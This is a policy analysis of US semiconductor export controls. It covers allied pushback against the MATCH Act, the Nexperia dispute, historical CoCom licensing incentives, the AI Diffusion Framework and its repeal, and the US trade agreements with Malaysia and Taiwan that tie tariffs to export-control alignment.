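The MATCH Act's sponsors want to stop China from buying "chokepoint" equipment that it cannot build itself, whether the seller is American or allied. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) also presents the bill as a way to close loopholes for servicing and for particular companies, and to put American firms on an equal footing. The toolmakers' sales figures support the complaint about listed companies, but they do not show that American firms lost most of that business to their rivals.

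Supporters also doubt that the executive branch will act on its own. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* observes that officials used to update the controls every year but had made no substantive changes to those on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. A statute would be harder for an administration to trade away in talks with Beijing.

In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that continued American and allied servicing support is speeding up China's progress on its own immersion machines, which are not yet ready for production. That strengthens the case for acting soon. Chiu also argues that existing American rules already offer a response. If so, action depends mainly on the administration's willingness to use them rather than on closing a gap in the law.

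Just Security describes the act as the stick that would accompany the STRIDE Act, a bill on coordinating controls with allies. It adds that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer have to compete with Chinese firms for ASML's machines. This would help them only if ASML can't make enough machines for everyone. Otherwise, ASML would just sell fewer machines.

### The objections in Europe and Japan

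The Dutch government objects most strongly to another country deciding what Dutch companies may sell. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen made the same point during a visit to Beijing (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). In December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma arranged to visit Washington on the 9th and 10th to argue against the act.

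If Congress passes the act anyway, the Dutch government's "message to the US administration will be to not enforce it," Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26, according to Stan (2026), *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, which draws on a Reuters account. This aim is realistic because the penalty depends so much on American officials. Sjoerdsma also said that the act would hurt chip industries in other European countries and that he was discussing a common response with them. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

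The Dutch government still cooperates with Washington. It joined the American-led Pax Silica group in June 2026, the same week it was lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). This and its own export controls suggest that it objects mainly to the bill's method and breadth.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and China's slow progress in lithography only partly supports his claim. But a ban on servicing would give Chinese factories one less reason to stay with ASML, because they could no longer count on keeping its machines running.

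Japan has at least as much to lose as the Netherlands, because Tokyo Electron depends heavily on Chinese customers, and Canon and Nikon could also be affected. Yet the Japanese government seems to have left most of the public opposition to the Dutch. It may prefer to negotiate privately with the United States, which it relies on for defence, so its silence is weak evidence that it accepts the act.

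### What China can do to companies that comply

China's *Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction by Foreign States* of April 2026 could expose ASML to contradictory orders. If the US Commerce Department forbade it to repair a machine at SMIC and Chinese authorities told it to ignore the ban, it would have to break one country's law. Chinese authorities could penalise its staff and repair centre in China. Rules that Beijing issued in 2021 already let Chinese companies sue for losses when someone obeys a foreign law that Beijing has prohibited them from following.

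Britain's 1980 law worked in much the same way, and the EU has had a blocking statute since 1996. The record of such laws is mixed. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU extended its statute to protect European companies that stayed. Total, Maersk and others left Iran anyway, because they had far more to lose in the United States. A government can therefore fail to keep its companies in a market even if it wins the argument about jurisdiction. ASML's choice would be harder, because China is a far more important customer than Iran was, and China can also hurt companies that do not make lithography machines.

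### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

The clearest recent example is Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. The United States added its Chinese parent, Wingtech, to the Entity List in December 2024. A September 2025 Commerce Department rule, which covered subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies, would have extended the listing to Nexperia. According to Dutch court documents, American officials had told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

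On September 30, the day after the American announcement, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block the company's major decisions. It said it was worried about the transfer of technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive.

China had meanwhile banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company packaged about 70% of the chips it made in Europe. Carmakers use these cheap chips in large numbers and could not quickly replace them. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and European carmakers and suppliers warned of stoppages. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on October 30, the United States suspended the subsidiary rule and China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

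Nexperia is an imperfect test of retaliation against export controls, because the Dutch took power over a Chinese-owned company rather than restricting sales to China. But the case shows how a small country's action can lead to losses in industries and countries that had no part in the decision. The German and Japanese governments now have their own reason to discourage the Dutch from provoking Beijing. The case also shows the risk of acting alongside Washington. The Americans suspended their rule as part of a bargain with China, while the Dutch were left with a dispute inside the company that continued after their order was no longer in force.

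### When pressure produces alignment

Unlike an ordinary penalty, the foreign direct product rule, if it worked perfectly, would end the ally's company's Chinese sales whether or not the ally's government cooperated. In the earlier example, the country that values denial at 3 would get 3 either way. If joining the controls brought Chinese retaliation worth 2, the country would get 1 by joining and 3 by waiting for Washington to impose them, provided Beijing blamed the Americans. Such a government might sensibly protest, miss the deadline and let the American rule take effect.

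An ally still has reasons to adopt its own controls rather than leave its companies subject to American ones. It keeps the licensing decisions, so it can approve a repair or a harmless sale without asking Washington. Its companies also avoid a direct conflict with China's rules on foreign jurisdiction, as long as Beijing treats a Dutch law differently from an American one. The threat of American rules is therefore most likely to persuade an ally that already supports most of the controls and wants to manage them itself. The Netherlands fits that description fairly well for advanced lithography, but less well for tools that make ordinary chips.

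Pressure also gives foreign companies a reason to remove American parts. After the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions in 1999, a European manufacturer that is now part of Thales Alenia Space designed satellites without controlled American components, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. By the time the United States relaxed its rules for most commercial satellites in 2014, American suppliers had lost business and buyers had learned to treat American parts as a risk.

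Chipmaking equipment is harder to remove from American jurisdiction. A toolmaker would have to replace every American part and also find chips made without American equipment, which hardly any factory could supply. In the next few years, removing American parts would therefore not exempt a toolmaker from a zero-content rule, but it would weaken Washington's leverage. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, already makes light sources for lithography machines, and Japanese toolmakers can buy many other components at home. If they switched to these suppliers, the United States could still claim jurisdiction over their machines, but it would have to enforce the rule by fining and blacklisting allied companies rather than by withholding parts.

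The MATCH Act is more likely to work if American officials use it to settle a few specific disputes, such as servicing at advanced factories, than if they apply the Senate's full list at once. A short list would burden allies less and give toolmakers less reason to redesign their products. Allies would also find the threat more credible, because carrying it out would damage the alliance less. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", but the only incentive it offers allies is relief from the threatened controls.

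## Easier licensing for countries with comparable controls

Washington can also reward countries that adopt comparable controls by making its own controlled goods easier to buy. Under a licensing preference, these countries can import the goods with a simpler licence or none at all. The United States gives up little by offering a preference, since its exporters want the sales anyway, and it can withhold the preference from governments that do not cooperate. In the earlier model, the preference is part of T, the benefit that a country loses if it sells to the target. The United States has offered such preferences since the 1980s. Some only saved the recipient a little paperwork, while others gave it access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

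### CoCom's offer to outsiders

By the 1980s, firms in newly industrialising countries could make many of the goods that CoCom controlled. CoCom had to either drop those goods from its list or bring the new suppliers into the system. Its members agreed who would approach which country, and they asked for five things, which the National Academies list as follows:

1. Import certificates and proof of delivery
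2. Control over re-exports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries
3. Control over exports of listed goods made at home
4. Help with checks on buyers before licensing and after shipment
5. Cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods in transit

Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act rewarded cooperating countries by requiring the government to license exports to them much as it licensed exports to CoCom members. Officials divided this treatment into nine benefits and promised to grant them gradually as a country put the five elements in place. The table shows when each country received each benefit and whether the National Academies thought in 1991 that the benefit had significant value.

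| Benefit | Significant value? | Austria | Finland | Singapore | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive goods without an individual licence | No | Dec 1987 | Aug 1987 | Oct 1987 | Jul 1987 | Aug 1987 |
| Controlled goods for government agencies without an individual licence | No | Dec 1987 | Nov 1988 | Oct 1987 | Jul 1987 | Aug 1987 |
| The same for other state-controlled bodies, except supercomputers | No | – | Nov 1988 | – | Jul 1987 | Aug 1987 |
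| Licence decisions in 15 days, or 30 if extended | No | Mar 1988 | Aug 1987 | – | – | Aug 1987 |
| Re-export of less advanced goods to China without US approval | Yes | Dec 1987 | Nov 1988 | – | – | Aug 1987 |
| More advanced goods under a bulk "distribution" licence | Yes | – | Nov 1988 | – | – | Jun 1986 |
| Goods that CoCom members only had to report, without an individual licence | Yes | – | Jul 1989 | – | – | Jul 1989 |
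| Re-export of most controlled goods to CoCom countries without US approval | Yes | – | Jul 1989 | – | – | Jul 1989 |
| Nearly all controlled goods on the terms planned for trade within CoCom | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

Switzerland and Finland each received eight benefits, Austria four, Sweden three and Singapore two. Austria was due to catch up with Switzerland and Finland by the end of 1990, while Sweden and Singapore had none of the valuable benefits. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and its first two benefits, due in late 1990, were minor. No country outside CoCom had the last benefit in the table, which was not yet final for CoCom members either.

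Some benefits lost their value because Washington gave similar terms to nearly everyone. A 1988 trade law widened a general licence for non-communist countries, which made the first benefit in the table almost redundant. The law also promised a much larger reward to any country whose controls the president certified as meeting certain standards. Most American exports to that country would need no licence, but by 1991 no president had certified any country.

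The offer was also weak because it came only from the United States. The National Academies found that CoCom as a whole gave outsiders no economic benefit for cooperating and imposed no real penalty if they refused. Most members rarely restricted sales of listed goods to countries outside the Soviet bloc and China, apart from munitions and items useful for weapons of mass destruction. Many lacked the licensing staff to treat one friendly country differently from another. A Swedish factory that had to wait for an American machine could therefore often order a German one. Some members were also reluctant to negotiate with outsiders because they considered the demands extraterritorial.

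Even so, five governments did enough to earn some licensing benefits within about three years. It is hard to tell how much the prospect of easier licensing influenced them. According to an earlier National Academies study, Washington already had cooperation arrangements with Austria, Switzerland and Sweden. Some of the benefits may therefore have rewarded what those governments were doing anyway.

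### The licence exception of September 2024

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a similar offer, mainly to US allies. It began requiring licences worldwide for a group of items that Wassenaar had not listed, but exempted countries that controlled the same items. The group excludes AI processors but includes quantum computers and their components, dry etching equipment, masks for EUV lithography, scanning electron microscopes, know-how for the newest transistor design and some 3D-printing equipment.

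BIS (2024) judges equivalence item by item. A country qualifies for an item if the technical parameters of its own control "substantially align" with the American ones. France, for example, qualified for quantum computers but not for EUV masks. Officials can apply this test by comparing two lists line by line, which makes it hard to dispute. But the test does not measure enforcement, so a government could apparently qualify with a strict list and lenient licensing.

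The first version of BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) listed eight countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. Only Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for all 24 entries, and Japan qualified for four. On September 17, nine days after Japan's new controls took effect, BIS added Denmark and Finland, and nine more entries for Japan. Norway followed on November 1. BIS added the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on December 2, bringing the total to fourteen countries, not including South Korea or Taiwan.

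The bureau quickly rewarded countries with matching controls, but the exception probably did little to persuade countries to adopt them. France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Italy had all adopted theirs months before the exception existed. Norway followed a month after it was introduced, but according to CSIS, its stated reason was that controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt them.

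The exception is also of little value to a close ally. Without it, an exporter shipping to most Wassenaar members has to apply for a licence, but the bureau presumes that it will approve the application. BIS's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) estimates that the September additions would save 50 submissions, or about 25 hours of work at roughly half an hour per form. Firms also avoid waiting for a decision, which probably matters more to them, but neither saving would persuade a government to give up large sales to China.

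CSIS reports that experts nevertheless see such exceptions as the future of export controls, and that the system already works as a de facto multilateral regime. One clear advantage over Wassenaar is that Russia cannot keep any country out. But the US government alone decides who qualifies, and participants don't have to tell each other when they refuse a licence. CSIS also warns that an important supplier may remain outside the system unless officials keep track of which companies make the technology.

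An exemption is worth more when it spares a country's firms from American jurisdiction. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States applied new foreign direct product rules to exports to Russia and Belarus. It fully or partly exempted countries that committed to substantially similar controls, and soon exempted South Korea too, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Korea Exempted from Russia Export Restrictions on Foreign-Made Products*. Korean firms could then deal with their own government's licensing officers instead of American ones. But the invasion itself had given many of these governments a reason to act, so this case does not show what an exemption could achieve with a reluctant partner.

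### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration made a much bigger offer in its last week in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on the destination. It put countries in three tiers:

- Eighteen partners could buy without limit and generally without a licence. Six were outside Europe: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland).
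- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and Macau stayed under the existing strict rules.
- All other countries, well over a hundred of them, faced a cap.

Under the rule, the government of a country in the exempt group had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country's firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served interests the country shared with the United States. Buyers in these countries still had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

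The bureau set the caps in total processing performance, the measure it also uses to decide which chips need a licence. The table converts the caps into numbers of chips standard in early 2025, using the figures in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each of those chips scores about 15,800, and a chip with twice that score would count twice as much toward a cap.

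| Route into a capped country | Limit in processing performance | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion per country through 2027 | 100,000 |
| Approved local company | 5.06 billion per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 |
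| Approved company from an exempt country | 7% of its worldwide computing power in any one capped country | Depends on the company |

Suppose a cloud company in Poland, which was in the capped group, had wanted 80,000 chips. The bureau would normally have approved licences until Poland as a whole had 50,000, and then refused the rest. If the Polish government had given Washington satisfactory security assurances, the country's allowance could have risen to 100,000. The company could also have applied for approved status. Its own limit would then have started at about 40,000 chips in early 2025 and grown each quarter until early 2027, and its chips would not have counted against Poland's allowance.

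The government route was meant to encourage countries to align their policies with America's. The White House said that governments signing an agreement would do so on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The rule itself mentioned only "appropriate national security assurances", which gave foreign governments much less guidance than CoCom's five elements. An agreement would not have moved a country into the exempt group, and it would not have helped a country that expected to buy fewer than 50,000 chips.

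A single local firm could gain 320,000 chips through the company route without any change in national law, compared with 50,000 for a government that changed its policies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Emirati company G42 as an example of a possible applicant. Firms had to make verifiable commitments on physical and computer security, and promise not to use the chips for abuses such as large-scale surveillance. The framework rewarded secure data centres more than it rewarded governments for controlling exports. This was reasonable if the main worry was theft from data centres, but it gave governments a weak incentive to police their resellers.

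### The objections and the withdrawal

The most detailed early criticism came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Its *Export Controls on AI Chips*, which responded to a draft of the rule, argued that caps would push customers toward Chinese chipmakers such as Biren. ITIF reasoned that customers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that a supplier that won their first orders would win later ones too. It also expected developing countries with low caps to move closer to Beijing.

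The danger from Chinese suppliers was probably small in the short run. The 200,000 processors that American officials expected Huawei to make in 2025 would have filled the basic allowances of only four countries, and Chinese companies needed those processors at home. Resentment was a more immediate risk. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the capped countries to passengers stuck in coach while others ride first-class. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the exempt group, although all 27 share a single market and a common control list. The draft that ITIF saw also exempted Poland and Switzerland, but the final rule capped both, even though Switzerland had earned eight of the nine benefits under section 5(k).

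ITIF also doubted that the caps were workable. If a country could import 25,000 chips and three American companies each wanted to sell it 10,000, officials would have to choose between them. The final rule partly addressed this by requiring a firm purchase order with each application and having the bureau publish running totals. Sellers would have known how much of an allowance was left, but the rule still encouraged them to rush their applications before a rival used it up.

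As an alternative, ITIF proposed controlling only the largest computing clusters, of 100,000 to 400,000 chips, which satellites can sometimes detect. This would have exempted most buyers, but it would also have missed the resellers through whom smuggled chips tend to pass, since resellers do not need large data centres.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reports the administration's view that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations. The administration promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The caps never took effect, so nobody knows how many governments would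 have changed their policies to get higher caps.

### Bilateral deals and the rule of November 2026

Washington began negotiating access country by country instead. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in the same week of May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports said the Emirates might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the Biden rule would have allowed the country over three years under ordinary licences. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules with America's, to prevent diversion, and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those they would build at home.

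Approvals came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Approving exports in smaller batches makes sense because officials can check what happened to one batch before they approve the next. But when a deal also depends on investment, other governments learn little from it about which export controls they would need to adopt. A poorer country with excellent customs enforcement might reasonably conclude that it couldn't get a similar deal because it had too little to invest.

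The United States decided to let China buy H200 chips and, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, AMD's MI325X. That decision reduced the value of good standing with Washington, because a country that restrains its exporters to get American chips gains less if China can buy some of the same chips for a fee.

The replacement for the Biden rule came in November 2026, eighteen months after the promise. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. It contains the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but it has no country caps and offers no larger allowance in return for better controls. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, calls the rule's exemption for companies with American headquarters a carve-out for the big American cloud companies.

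The preference in these five countries therefore depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of what the host government does. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Malaysia had required permits for American AI chips for sixteen months when Washington put it on the list. American officials may have had good evidence that the permits were not working, but other governments will notice that Malaysia adopted a control Washington wanted and then received stricter treatment.

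### Which governments chip access can influence

Access to AI chips is a poor reward for the countries that make chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands were in the exempt group under the Biden rule, and neither is among the five countries that now need licences. More access would give them almost no benefit, so the United States could only threaten to take away what they have. Doing so would hurt Nvidia and the American cloud companies that operate there, as well as two governments whose cooperation the United States needs.

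The offer suits countries that buy chips and that smugglers also use as transit points. The United States mostly wants countries such as Malaysia and the Emirates to require re-export permits, share customs records and give inspectors access. Some resellers would lose business, but that business is probably small compared with a national data-centre industry. The threat to refuse chips is also credible, because the United States has its own reason to withhold them from a country where many disappear. Since the buyer still has to pay for the chips, easier licensing is worth only as much as access is worth beyond the price, which is a great deal to a government planning a large AI industry and very little to one without such plans.

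The United States has more leverage than it did under section 5(k), when other CoCom members sold to outsiders without asking for much in return. American companies now design most of the world's AI chips, and no ally could supply a comparable processor in large numbers. For the etching tools and microscopes in the 2024 exception, American leverage is closer to what it was in the 1980s, because buyers can turn to Japanese or European suppliers. If Chinese AI chips become good and plentiful enough to export, threatening to withhold American ones will be much less effective.

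The United States cannot easily take back chips it has already let a country buy, but it can refuse to license the next generation. Processors go out of date within a few years, so this is a serious threat to anyone running a data centre. The Biden rule helped preserve this leverage by capping most licences at one year and raising approved companies' limits each quarter. Delivering hundreds of thousands of chips at once would give up most of it.

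Partners also have to believe that the reward will last if they do their part, and the American record on this is bad. The Biden offer lasted four months. A statute might last longer, but section 5(k) was a statute too, and officials still withheld its most valuable terms from most of the countries that cooperated.

A published test would help with both problems, because a government could see what it had to do and complain if Washington ignored the result. CoCom's five elements are still a good starting point. They cover proof of delivery, re-exports, inspections and free-trade zones, where AI chips go missing, whereas the September 2024 test only compares lists. Singapore received two minor benefits under the old system in 1987, was in the capped group in January 2025 and has needed licences since November 2026. With such a checklist, its government could at least find out how to get off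 the list.

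## Tariff cuts in exchange for export control alignment

Easier licensing appeals mainly to governments that want more American technology, but almost every government wants lower US tariffs on its exports. Under a tariff preference, the United States lowers import duties on a country's goods, such as furniture or rubber gloves, and the country promises in return to restrict its exports of chips and other sensitive goods. The United States signed such agreements with Malaysia in October 2025 and with Taiwan in February 2026. Eight days after the Taiwan agreement was signed, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which both deals were based.

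### What a tariff cut can buy

Suppose a country sells the United States $40 billion of goods a year, and the American duty on them falls by five percentage points. Importers save $2 billion a year. If they pass half of that to the exporters through higher prices, the exporting country gains about $1 billion a year. If its firms earn $200 million a year by reselling AI chips to China, the country would gain much more from the tariff cut than it would lose by stopping the resales, even if its government saw no point in denying China the chips. This is the country with D = 3 in the earlier model, which no threat of collapse can deter.

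The same cut would not persuade a country whose toolmaker earns $2 billion a year in China. The Netherlands is also a difficult case because the EU negotiates tariffs for all its members, while each government licenses its own exports. The United States would probably have to cut tariffs for all 27 members in exchange for a decision that only the Dutch government can make.

A tariff cut also creates domestic support for export controls. Glove makers and furniture factories have a reason to lobby for controls that cost them nothing, while the chip resellers who lose business are few. This may be the best argument for using tariffs, because an ordinary export control has obvious losers and hardly any organised winners.

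### What Malaysia promised

Article 5.2 of the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) requires Malaysia to align its rules with "all unilateral export controls in force" in the United States and to stop its companies from weakening those controls, including by backfilling. Malaysia must also cooperate through the existing multilateral regimes, although it belongs to none of them.

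Taken literally, "all" would cover American controls on trade with Cuba as well as those on AI chips. The text also doesn't specify whether "in force" means the controls that existed at signing or whatever Washington adopts later. But Malaysia is to act "through its domestic regulatory process", which gives it some control over how and when it complies. Article 5.2 sets no deadline, whereas another article gives Malaysia two years to ban imports made with forced labour.

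The ban on backfilling requires Malaysia to do more than copy a list. If an American firm had to stop selling test equipment to a Chinese chip factory, and a Malaysian firm offered a comparable machine, Malaysia would have to block the sale even if no Malaysian rule covered the machine. The agreement does not define backfilling, so the two governments could easily disagree about a Malaysian company that had supplied the same factory for years and then received a larger order.

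The wording on the Entity List is softer. Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to restricting" its citizens' dealings with listed companies, in line with its own laws. It could probably meet this requirement by discussing particular companies with American officials and restricting dealings with some of them.

In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls and investment reviews, but it is not required to. In November 2026 it included Malaysia among the five countries that need licences for advanced AI chips, and the clause would have given Malaysia no grounds to complain.

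The United States offered Malaysia modest tariff concessions. *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, from Malaysia's trade ministry, reproduces a joint statement in which the United States agreed to "maintain at 19 percent" its so-called reciprocal tariff on Malaysian goods and to exempt certain products. For most exporters, the benefit was only that a recently imposed US tariff would not rise.

No tribunal can settle disputes under the agreement between the United States and Malaysia. If one government thinks the other has broken a promise, it should hold consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. Either government can leave with 180 days' notice. The United States can also terminate the agreement and restore the earlier tariff if Malaysia signs a new trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail. Article 7.4 lets both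 sides impose additional tariffs in response to unfair trade practices or import surges, for security, or for "other similar reasons".

### What Taiwan promised

The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so their representative offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), signed the second agreement. AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) has much more detailed export control provisions than the Malaysian agreement.

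| Subject | Malaysia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| General American tariff | Stays at 19% | Falls from 20% to 15% |
| American export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align with controls in force, particularly the foreign direct product rule on semiconductors |
| Backfilling | Ensure that companies do not do it | Ensure that it does not happen |
| Diversion | No separate duty for chips | New rules to keep chips, equipment and advanced computing items from "covered nations" |
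| Catch-all controls | Not mentioned | Legal reform to allow them for national security, beyond weapons of mass destruction |
| Intangible technology | Not mentioned | Legal reform to control it |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Administrative and criminal |
| Entity List | Cooperate with a view to restricting dealings | The same, with regular consultation |
| Notice to leave | 180 days | Six months |

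The tariff cut was larger than five points for many goods. According to *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026), the 20% tariff was added to the normal duty, the rate the United States charges most countries, whereas the new 15% rate would include that duty. A Taiwanese product with a normal duty of 5% would therefore go from 25% to 15%, and one with no normal duty from 20% to 15%.

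The obligations on catch-all controls and intangible technology address gaps that CSIS found in allied law. Controls on intangible technology cover transfers that don't pass through customs, such as when an engineer emails a chip design or explains a process over the phone. The "covered nations" are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, a list taken from an American law on military purchasing.

Taiwan also got a firmer promise that the American side "will" consider how well Taiwan carries out its security commitments when deciding on tariff exceptions and other trade preferences. For export licensing, the text uses "may", as Malaysia's does. An obligation to consider something is still weak, but the tariff promise is the clearest link between export controls and tariffs in either agreement.

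*The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (Lin, 2026) argues that the deal's export control provisions have no precedent in American trade agreements. Their detail is new, but Malaysia had accepted a broad duty to align four months earlier. Cambodia accepted similar language on alignment and backfilling in an agreement signed the same day as Malaysia's. The EU made a looser commitment in an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, saying it planned to work towards American-style security requirements for AI chips.

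### What "alignment" requires

Yee's article examines what alignment requires of Taiwan, and the text leaves much room for argument. For example, a Taiwanese company that assembles servers with Nvidia chips may already need an American licence to sell them to a buyer in Thailand. On a narrow reading, Taiwan only has to require its own licence for the same shipment, so that Taiwanese customs officers can stop it and prosecutors can bring a case.

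On a broader reading, Taiwan would need its own version of the foreign direct product rule, covering goods that companies in other countries make with Taiwanese technology. Taiwan would then be claiming authority over factories in countries such as Japan, which it has never done and might find diplomatically awkward. On the broadest reading, Taiwan would have to refuse every sale that Washington refuses.

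The narrow reading seems most likely. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry wants to keep the island from becoming a loophole for restricted chips and servers. Local licensing of goods under US export controls would achieve most of that.

Taiwan also has to align with rules that keep changing. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, pressed the Bureau of Industry and Security to clarify that its due diligence rule for contract chipmakers was still in force. A rule is hard for Taiwan to copy when its status in the United States is unclear. The agreement also doesn't specify whether Taiwan must relax a control when the United States does, as the United States did for the H200 a month before the signing.

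Lin sees a practical advantage in putting these duties in an agreement between governments. Until now, he argues, cooperation has depended too much on a single company, TSMC, obeying American law. If Taiwan enforces similar rules itself, both governments become responsible for them, and small server resellers come under the same local enforcement as TSMC.

### What Taiwan has done so far

The Taiwanese agreement takes effect the day after both sides confirm that they have finished their domestic procedures. Taiwan's include a review by its legislature, according to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The agreement was not yet in force on May 28, according to the Federal Register's *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026), and the legislature does not appear to have approved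 it since.

Washington has nevertheless carried out part of a separate investment memorandum that the two sides signed in January 2026, capping tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15% and removing certain metal tariffs from aircraft components. In that memorandum, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan promised to guarantee up to $250 billion of credit. The tariff relief Taiwan has received therefore came mainly from an investment deal, so it is weak evidence of what Taiwan's export control promises were worth.

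Taiwan's export rules are changing, but slowly. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, eight months before the agreement. A year later, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were still not a crime in Taiwan, and Taiwanese leaders were uncomfortable about restricting such an important industry, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* describes a plan for tougher penalties. In November 2026, the economics ministry was still planning to align Taiwan's rules with the foreign direct product rule.

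It is hard to say how much of this the tariff deal caused. Taiwan had its own reasons to act, including the Sophgo affair, the Super Micro case (in which one defendant worked at the company's Taiwan office) and fear of the Chinese military. The agreement may have helped officials overcome resistance from industry, but Taiwan would probably have tightened some controls anyway.

### After the Supreme Court ruling

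On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The 19% tariff on Malaysian goods and the 20% tariff on Taiwanese goods were both based on that law. Because Taiwan's agreement was not yet in force, Taiwan seems never to have received the 15% rate it had negotiated.

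The administration first filled the gap with a tariff under a law that limits such measures to 150 days. On July 24, citing forced labour, it imposed new tariffs of 10–12.5% on 60 economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices. According to Focus Taiwan's *米国が新関税発動* (2026), Taiwan's rate was 10%, but goods whose normal duty was already 10% or more faced no additional tariff. Malaysia's rate was also 10%, and Mohd. Ghazali's *Tarif AS* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government welcomed this as lower than most countries' rates.

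For a while, both were better off than under the agreements they had signed. A tariff preference is worth only what it saves a partner compared with the tariff it would otherwise pay, and the Court had removed most of that saving.

In March, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, called the agreement "null and void". There is no sign that Malaysia gave formal notice of termination, and it did not need to, because it had not ratified the agreement. In June, Johari told parliament that trade with the United States had grown by 10.1% in the first four months of the year even without ratification, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). By July, he had promised to consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

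Johari then began to rely on the agreement himself. The United States was considering a further 18% tariff on Malaysian goods over excess production capacity, which would bring the total to 28%. Bernama's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that he argued the United States had promised to cap the tariff at 19%. He said that Malaysia had no excess capacity, and that American officials had counted materials its factories import from countries that have it. Malaysia has until early 2027 to contest the tariff, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

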